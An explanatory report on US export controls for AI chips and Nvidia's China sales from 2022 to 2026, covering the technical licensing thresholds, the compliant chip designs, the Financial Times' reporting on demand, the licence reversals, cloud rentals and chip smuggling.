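# Financial Times reporting on US chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

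## What do the US rules restrict, and which chips did Nvidia design to comply?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials refuse applications by default. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the main supplier of chips for training and running AI models. It responded to the first two versions of the rules by designing chips for Chinese customers that were just weak enough to fall outside them. The Financial Times (FT), a London business daily, broke several of the main stories about those chips and the demand for them.

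Some of the FT's coverage rests on documents. In November 2023 its reporters drew on leaked papers and four people familiar with the matter to describe three new Nvidia chips for China, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops three new AI chips for China*. Other stories rest on unnamed sources alone or on analysts' forecasts, and the paper also runs opinion columns and interviews with executives. The reporting matters because the US government does not publish individual licence decisions and Chinese buyers seldom disclose their orders. Reuters and Bloomberg often relay an FT story within hours, which can make one report look like several. When Reuters relayed an FT story about Chinese chip orders in August 2023, in a version that Malay Mail printed, it credited the order figures to the FT and added that Nvidia declined to comment and that the four buyers had not immediately replied.

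### Why developers want the chips, and how licensing works

Training and running an AI model both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do many of these operations at once, and developers link thousands of them to train a large model. Most Chinese AI companies had also built their models on Nvidia's programming tools, the FT reported in July 2024, and switching to chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, would take time and money. A Baidu employee told the FT in 2023 that without Nvidia's chips "we can't pursue the training for any large language model", a remark that Data Center Dynamics repeated. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia.

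The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes export controls and grants licences. Each entry on its list of controlled products sets technical thresholds and destinations, and a company whose product meets the thresholds must apply for a licence before shipping it to those destinations. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and another entry for computers that contain them, so that buyers could not avoid the chip controls by ordering complete servers. Nvidia has its leading chips made in Taiwan, but BIS also extended the controls to certain foreign-made products that derive from US technology or software.

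BIS said the rule was meant to limit China's ability to use advanced computing for nuclear and other weapons design, military decision-making, and intelligence gathering and surveillance. A year later, it described its approach as calibrated, aimed at key technologies without unduly interfering in commerce. Restricting only some chips required numerical thresholds, and Nvidia could design chips that stayed below them.

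### The October 2022 test

A chip needed a licence for China under the 2022 rule only if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions and all connections but leaving out traffic to memory;
- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling, came to 4,800 or more.

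Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's modes give different scores, the highest counts. Nvidia advertises doubled speeds for models with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the BIS rule uses the undoubled ("dense") speed.

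The first condition concerns interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Hetzner (2023) explained in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that chips with fast connections are especially suited to the large networked clusters that train AI models. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the connections without changing the processor.

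Nvidia made the A800 for China by slowing NVLink, the chip-to-chip connection, on the A100, then one of its two leading AI chips. The A100's datasheet lists 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second and 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA, 2021). Its processing score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it met both conditions for restriction. The A800 had the same processor. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for people selling servers with the chip, gives the NVLink speed as the only difference between the two, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

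Press accounts differ on that figure. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Nvidia had halved the speed to 300 gigabytes a second. But NVIDIA's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 and Lenovo's guide to the data-centre version both give 400, so 400 is the better figure and the cut was a third. The legal result is the same either way, because even 400 plus the 64 gigabytes a second of the A800's other main connection is 464, well under the limit of 600.

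Nvidia made the H800 in the same way from the H100, the A100's more powerful successor. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy analyst, described the H800 in written testimony to the House science committee as a degraded H100 built specifically to satisfy the two-part test. The H800 was still a powerful chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its V3 and R1 models on H800 clusters, with groups of 144 chips generating the output, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

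### The October 2023 test

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It replaced the interconnect condition with two measures.

Total processing performance is essentially the old processing score with a tighter definition. The formula is 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bit length), with the 2 included because the industry customarily counts a multiplication and an addition as separate operations. For a chip like the A100, it gives the same 4,992 as before. Performance density is that total divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, excluding those with older, flat transistor designs. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling many small chips, each below the limit,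 into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips.

The new entry has two tiers. A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier if it has

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls into the lower tier if it has

- total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
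- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters need a licence to ship upper-tier data-centre chips to China, and applications face a presumption of denial. They may ship lower-tier chips after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale and can block it. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China to many more countries, partly because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

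The table applies both tests to three chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the areas of the A100 and the H100, and the H20 uses the same silicon as the H100. The densities are calculated by dividing by these areas. The H20's speeds come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
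| Dense 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| Multiplied by 16 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| NVLink speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| October 2022 test | licence needed | outside the rule | outside the rule |
| October 2023 test | licence needed | licence needed | outside the rule |

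The 2023 rule restricted the A800 because slow connections to other chips no longer exempted it. It used the A100's processor, so its total processing performance exceeded the 4,800 threshold, and it would also have failed the performance density test. BIS had set the rule to take effect on 17 November 2023, but the Biden administration brought the date forward for Nvidia's chips. Lenovo had withdrawn its A800 products by 26 October.

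Nvidia designed the H20 around the same limits. Its total processing performance of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the first lower-tier condition begins, and its density of 2.91 is below the 3.2 at which the second begins. Nvidia announced two smaller chips alongside it, the L20 and the L2, which are similarly close to the limits. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives the L20 a density of 3.13, against the limit of 3.2, and the L2 a total processing performance of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. These figures support the claim by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, published by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

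The density formula helped Nvidia comply because it divides a chip's total performance by the area of the whole logic die, including any part that the manufacturer has disabled or slowed down. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with 41% fewer working cores. Its 16-bit speed is only about 15% of the H100's, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix arithmetic in the remaining cores. Both changes lower the total performance while the area stays the same. Because the rules no longer tested interconnect speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 a faster NVLink than the A100's.

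### Why a chip with so little processing power was still useful

Neither test measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. The 2022 text explicitly excluded memory traffic, and the 2023 formulas count only arithmetic performance and chip area. The H20 appealed to buyers mostly because it could have high memory bandwidth and still comply.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read through the model's stored numbers, and it does comparatively little arithmetic on each one. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for the H100. The H20 also has more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

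*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) reduces this to one ratio for each chip, peak operations per second divided by bytes read per second. For the H20, using 8-bit arithmetic, that is 296 ÷ 4.0, or about 74 operations per byte. For the H100 it is about 590. If a task needs fewer than 74 operations for each byte it reads, memory speed limits the H20, and its lower arithmetic speed hardly matters. Generating output at ordinary loads falls in this range. The H20 is weak at reading in a long prompt, which takes far more operations per byte because the chip can process many tokens at a time.

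According to SemiAnalysis, the H20 is more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, about what the difference in memory speed alone would predict. The advantage depends on the workload. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) used a performance model to predict how changes to the H20's design would affect throughput for a small, 8-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests. It predicted that removing some of the memory would have little effect unless the chip also had many more cores. For training, where arithmetic matters most, it would take between six and seven H20s to match the peak 16-bit speed of one H100.

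The 2023 rule achieved much of what BIS intended. The bureau's stated concern was chips for training AI models, and the H20 was a poor substitute for an H100 in training. But the rule's thresholds placed almost no limit on chips for running models.

### What the FT reported about demand

In August 2023, while the A800 was still legal, the FT reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5bn of Nvidia chips. Multiple people familiar with the matter told the FT that about $1bn was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year. Two people close to Nvidia told it that the other $4bn was for GPUs due in 2024 (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). The companies rushed to order partly because they feared tighter US rules.

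Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the total. It told Qian's outlet, Yicai, that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. The FT's figures are at least consistent with each other. The $1bn order works out at $10,000 a chip, as does a separate ByteDance order in the same story for nearly 70,000 A800s at about $700m. The size of the figures is also plausible, since Nvidia attributed 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue to China. On first-quarter sales of $4.3bn, that is around $1bn a quarter, or roughly the $4bn a year that the FT reported for 2024.

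The $4bn in orders is good evidence of what the four companies wanted in the summer of 2023, but it doesn't reliably show what they received. Experts told Yicai that new controls generally spare confirmed orders, but the October 2023 rule did not exempt them. The licence requirement applied to the export itself, so an A800 due for delivery in 2024 needed a licence regardless of when the customer had ordered it.

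In the second story, published in July 2024 and republished by The Irish Times, the FT cited forecasts by unnamed analysts that Nvidia would deliver more than 1 million H20s over the coming months. At $12,000 to $13,000 each, those chips would bring in more than $12bn in China that year, compared with the $10.3bn Nvidia earned there from all its products in the financial year to January 2024. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 of its competing Ascend 910B chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the FT that the H20 looked weaker than the 910B on paper but was "a decent bit ahead" in use because of its memory. Nvidia declined to comment on the forecasts.

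Nvidia's annual filing for the year to January 2025 reported $17.1bn in revenue from China and Hong Kong, about 13% of its total, according to Quartz. The FT had suggested a share closer to 10%. The filing is compatible with the forecast of $12bn in H20 sales but cannot confirm it, because the $17.1bn also includes gaming chips and everything else Nvidia sold there. Nvidia took $2.5bn from China in the quarter to April 2024, when the H20 was only starting to ship, which leaves $14.6bn for the other nine months. H20 sales of $12bn would have been about four-fifths of that, leaving fairly little for other products. H20 revenue seems likely to have been near the forecast, though a figure a few billion dollars lower would fit the accounts equally well.

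Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, later gave a broadly consistent estimate. He said in an April 2025 interview that more than 1 million H20s had reached China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). He may have been relying on the same analysts as the FT, so his estimate may not be independent. He spoke just after the Trump administration blocked further H20 sales, a decision it later reversed.

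## Why did Nvidia's permitted sales to China start and stop in 2025 and 2026?

By 2025 Nvidia could sell an AI chip in China only if the US and Chinese governments both allowed it, and they seldom did at the same time. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and cleared it again that summer, just as Beijing began to steer Chinese companies away from it. In December President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a much faster chip, the H200, but Beijing restricted it too. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s that it still had US permission to sell.

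### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia itself disclosed the H20 restriction in a securities filing in April 2025, so this first step does not depend on anonymous sources. US officials had told the company that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which was covered by the October 2023 thresholds. The officials said they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

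The restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. Lim (2025) called the restriction a ban in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, and in practice it was one, although Nvidia could still apply for licences. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5bn, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it had already committed to buy. It eventually booked $4.5bn because it reused some of the materials.

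Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Lim that any trade deal between the US and China would probably include chip controls. His prediction looked right within three months, when Nvidia announced on 14 July that the US government had assured it of H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to an agreement with Beijing on rare-earth magnets. That link made it harder to see the April restriction as purely a security measure.

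Nvidia still had no licences. The FT reported that the Commerce Department began issuing them on 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump.

### The 15% deal

On 10 August the FT reported that in return Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would pay 15% of its revenue from MI308 sales there. The FT cited people familiar with the arrangement, including a US official. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported the same deal, citing one unnamed person, and credited the FT with reporting it first. That person may have been among the FT's sources, so the Bloomberg report is only weak corroboration. Trump provided much stronger confirmation on 11 August, when he told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%.

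The deal had two obvious legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the 2018 law that governs export licences bars the government from charging fees for considering applications. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, although they had little power to refuse because they could not sell without a licence.

Critics objected to the deal on security grounds. *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) quoted Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that the government should not allow H20 sales if they endangered national security, and had no reason to penalise them if they did not. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, thought the administration was giving up security protections for revenue. The administration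 replied that the H20 was less advanced than the chips it let allies buy, and that selling it would strengthen American dominance in technology. Those are reasons to allow the sales, but they do not explain the 15% charge, which made the sales less attractive to the companies.

The arrangement seems to have raised little or no money from Nvidia. The government's share would have been $1.8bn on the $12bn of H20s that analysts thought Nvidia had sold in China in 2024. But in its quarterly filing in late August 2025, Nvidia disclosed no shipments under the new licences and noted that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia sold about $50m of H20s the next quarter, so the government's share could have been at most $7.5m, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

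### Beijing's restrictions

Nvidia blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and competition from Chinese chips. Beijing had started to apply pressure before the first H20 licence. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden means of access or control. Nvidia denied this. In August the FT reported that Chinese officials were discouraging H20 purchases, partly because senior leaders had felt insulted by remarks from Lutnick, who had said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

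The FT reported that the CAC went further in September and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had made for China. The paper cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips and had already begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

The FT later revised the story to remove a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips. Anyone who relied on the first version could easily have overstated what the CAC had done, because an instruction to stop buying one product is much narrower than a ban on a supplier. Huang told reporters he was disappointed, which suggests that he took the report seriously but does not confirm its details.

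The FT reported on Beijing's plans again in December, after Washington changed its policy. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. Nvidia still could not sell them newer generations of chip. The decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The H200 does 16-bit arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier.

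The FT reported the next day that Chinese regulators intended to limit access to the H200. Buyers would probably have to apply for permission and explain why Chinese chips could not meet their needs. The policy was still under discussion at the time, but Reuters later found that Beijing had restricted H200 imports.

### The H200 licences

BIS put Trump's decision into a rule in January 2026. For chips up to roughly the H200's level, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Applicants had to meet several conditions:

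- US customers must be able to get enough of the chip, and Chinese orders must not take up manufacturing capacity that those customers need.
- The total processing performance shipped to China must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep the chips out of military use.

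The testing requirement forced chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States, where importers owed a 25% tariff on them. The government had in effect replaced a share of export revenue with an import tax, which has a stronger legal basis.

A BIS spokesperson later described the conditions as "significant additional national security-related requirements". Critics doubted the conditions would work. According to Lawfare, Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought they would neither stop China's AI industry from catching up nor keep the chips from its military. He thought the only sensible policy was to ban all AI chip exports to China.

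The licences did not lead to steady sales. In March 2026 the FT reported that Nvidia had stopped making chips for China. But in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed data-centre products there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, so either the stop was temporary or it had plenty of stock. In May 2026 the FT reported that Chinese customs had banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card with reduced memory that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Buyers can use such cards to run AI models, so the ban may have extended Beijing's campaign against Nvidia's data-centre chips.

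The House Foreign Affairs Committee released a set of BIS's licence decisions on 19 November 2026. By 11 May, BIS had approved the export or transfer of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had requested. The figures combine the H200 with AMD's roughly comparable MI325X.

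The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together a little under a third of the total. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That designation does not itself prohibit exports, but it helps explain why the committee's release attracted so much attention.

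Nvidia probably sold far fewer chips than had been approved. Its $2.4bn of sales would amount to only 200,000 chips at the H20's price of about $12,000, and fewer at the H200's higher price. Reuters reported in November that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. It also reported that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

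Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own account of "limited shipments". At the H20's price, that many chips would be worth $7.2bn, three times what Nvidia sold in the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier, or may not have completed them. The Reuters figure may also be too high.

### Huang's resignation and Nvidia's halt

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. He had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected her of spying for China. Huamani and Madhani reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) that, according to Attorney General Todd Blanche, the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy.

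Five days after the resignation, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The company's sales forecast included no such shipments. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. A spokesperson later confirmed that shipments had stopped despite existing US approvals.

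The timing suggests that the scandal played a part. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security dynamics were "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company also set up a board committee to oversee national security and export compliance, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). But Beijing was already holding up imports, so Nvidia may have given up relatively little by stopping sales. The public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

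Huang was out of the job for 11 days. The board voted unanimously on 23 November to bring him back, after Trump had publicly called for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export compliance. Huang's return did not restart the shipments, and in early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

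### The position in Washington in December 2026

The administration did not want to tighten the rules on older chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", a few days after the government had moved to curb Chinese companies' remote access to newer chips. But Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for its delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Trump said he had not lost confidence in Lutnick.

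Congress was less patient, and the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). At the committee's hearing with Huang on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the opening statement of the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him.

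On the same day Scott backed the addition of three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last that the measures needed from congressional leaders, and set out what they would do:

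- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. It would also target remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML, and would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

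These bills predate the scandal, though it helped them. By July, their supporters expected them to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Beijing objected at the time that such curbs threatened global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on export-control measures in late October, before Huang resigned, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

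An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the new measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had still not released the final text.

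The proposed ban would apply only to chips at Blackwell's level, so it would not cover the H200. Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s in China, but Congress would have 30 days to block each licence, and Beijing would still have to allow the imports.

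## How did Chinese companies get restricted Nvidia computing power?

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in China or abroad, or buy smuggled ones. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, because US export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated computing power supplied over a network as a service. Sending the restricted chips to China without a licence broke US law, but Chinese law let buyers there trade them once they had paid the import tariffs.

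### Renting inside China

In March 2023, five months after the first US controls, the FT reported that iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company, was renting access to A100s. iFlytek had been on the US entity list since 2019, which meant exports to it needed a special licence. Two staff members with direct knowledge told the FT about the rentals, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Three senior employees told the paper that SenseTime, a facial-recognition company also under US sanctions, had bought banned components through intermediaries. The FT also reported that AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud provider started by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business, charged $10 an hour for access to eight A100s.

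Washington think tanks soon took up the story. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cited the iFlytek case as evidence of a gap in the rules and set out options ranging from doing nothing to licensing cloud services according to the customer's purpose. It described controls on particular customers as the most practical option, because BIS was already set up to impose them, but warned that companies on control lists keep changing their names.

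CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the report gave no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China. A provider in China could have been using A100s that it bought before October 2022, without anyone breaking the rules, and a US licence requirement for cloud services would hardly have affected it. CSET thought the only legal tool was a control on what "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) may do. It advised against using that tool to cut off all of China, partly because foreign providers could respond by taking Americans off their China sales teams.

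In September 2024, the FT reported that four small Chinese cloud companies were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American providers charged about $10. People in the industry told the paper that prices were low because Nvidia chips were plentiful in China and evasion of the controls was widespread. Eighteen months earlier, AI-Galaxy had charged $10, so rents may have fallen by around 40%.

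Prices like these are good evidence that A100s were easy to find, but weaker evidence that they were smuggled. The A100 was four years old by then. Chinese companies had legally bought many of them before October 2022, and could buy A800s, which have the same processor, for another year. Weak demand would also have lowered rental prices.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by buying chips for their own data centres overseas. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company could import the same chips without a licence and rent them to Alibaba. This created an opening for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

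In November 2025 the FT reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, citing people with direct knowledge. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese owners, and offshore training had grown since Washington blocked the H20 that April. DeepSeek was an exception, because it had built up its own stock of Nvidia chips. CSET had suggested in 2023 that Chinese companies might turn to offshore data centres if the chips available at home fell far enough behind.

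A year later the FT reported that Nvidia itself had begun to limit the practice. Five people familiar with the matter said Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The limit applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed it on verbally, so there may be no document to confirm the report. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of it.

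A percentage cap would still have let providers rent many chips to Chinese customers. A provider with 10,000 H100s could have rented out 4,900 of them this way, and a larger provider could have rented out more.

### The remote-access rule

The US government imposed an absolute limit soon afterwards. BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS introduced for individual chips in 2023.

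An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure and the newer B200 scores 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. That is small for training a leading model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score as the H100, and renting that many would be 2.7 times the limit.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against simple workarounds. Operators must add together the capacity of data centres they have networked to work as one. An operator that bought chips for other customers also needs a licence before reassigning them to Chinese customers above the limit.

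The new rule regulates the hardware according to its use, so BIS did not have to redefine renting as an export. This also gives BIS authority over foreign providers that employ no Americans. The approach CSET had examined lacked that authority, which was its main weakness. BIS had put cloud computing outside the export rules in opinions of 2009 and 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

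Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for companies that rent out AI chips, because they could lose access to the next generation. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which should help companies such as ByteDance.

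The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion (the movement of chips to forbidden buyers or countries) unusually high. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally withdrew most of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government had never enforced.

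The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and made claims about the legality of earlier data centres that had served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and they fit poorly with the bureau's earlier opinions. The rule's origin was also unusual, as the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

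Enforcement will depend on what providers know about their customers. A Chinese company that rents through a foreign shell could escape the limit if the provider does not discover who owns the shell company.

### The $1bn of smuggled chips

In July 2025, the FT published its best-documented account of smuggling, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Wu and Olcott (2025) estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1bn of restricted Nvidia processors in the three months after Washington blocked the H20. They reviewed dozens of sales contracts and company filings, spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals, saw photographs of packaging, and visited the registered offices of one large seller.

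Most of the demand was for the B200, which American companies were using to train their latest models. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui sold it in ready-built racks of eight, and also sold H100s and H200s. One distributor claimed to have sold ten racks of the more powerful GB200 at about $5.6m each, but the FT could not verify this.

The largest named seller was an Anhui company whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". Its owners founded it in February 2025, when traders already expected a ban on the H20. The FT estimated that it and its affiliates had sold close to $400m of B200 racks, from at least two shipments of a few hundred racks each. A rack cost more than RMB 4m in mid-May and RMB 3m to 3.5m in July (about $420,000 to $490,000). At those prices, $400m would have bought roughly 700 to 950 racks, which is consistent with the reported shipments.

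The other $600m is harder to check. Wu and Olcott based the total on contracts and on people who knew of the transactions, but they did not publish a breakdown. Gate of the Era sold some racks through secondary distributors, so the same rack could appear in two contracts and be counted twice. The FT does not explain in the article how it dealt with this. The $1bn is also an estimate of sales, so some of the H100s and H200s it includes could have entered China before the three months began. The B200s probably did not, since they first became available there in large numbers in mid-May.

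Nvidia did not directly dispute the total, and the FT found no evidence that it was involved in the sales or knew of them. The company told the FT that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia serviced only authorised products. This lack of support may have deterred the biggest companies, which also had foreign operations to protect. The main buyers were independent data-centre operators, who rented out the computing power. Smuggled chips could therefore supply the same domestic rental market that the FT had described in 2023 and 2024.

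### Is the $1bn figure plausible?

If every sale had been a B200 at July prices, $1bn would have bought between 16,000 and 19,000 chips, a rate of about 70,000 a year. In June 2025, before the FT's article, the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The rate implied by the FT's figure is well within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it. Chinese buyers were paying about 50% more than American ones, so the same goods would have cost around $670m in the United States.

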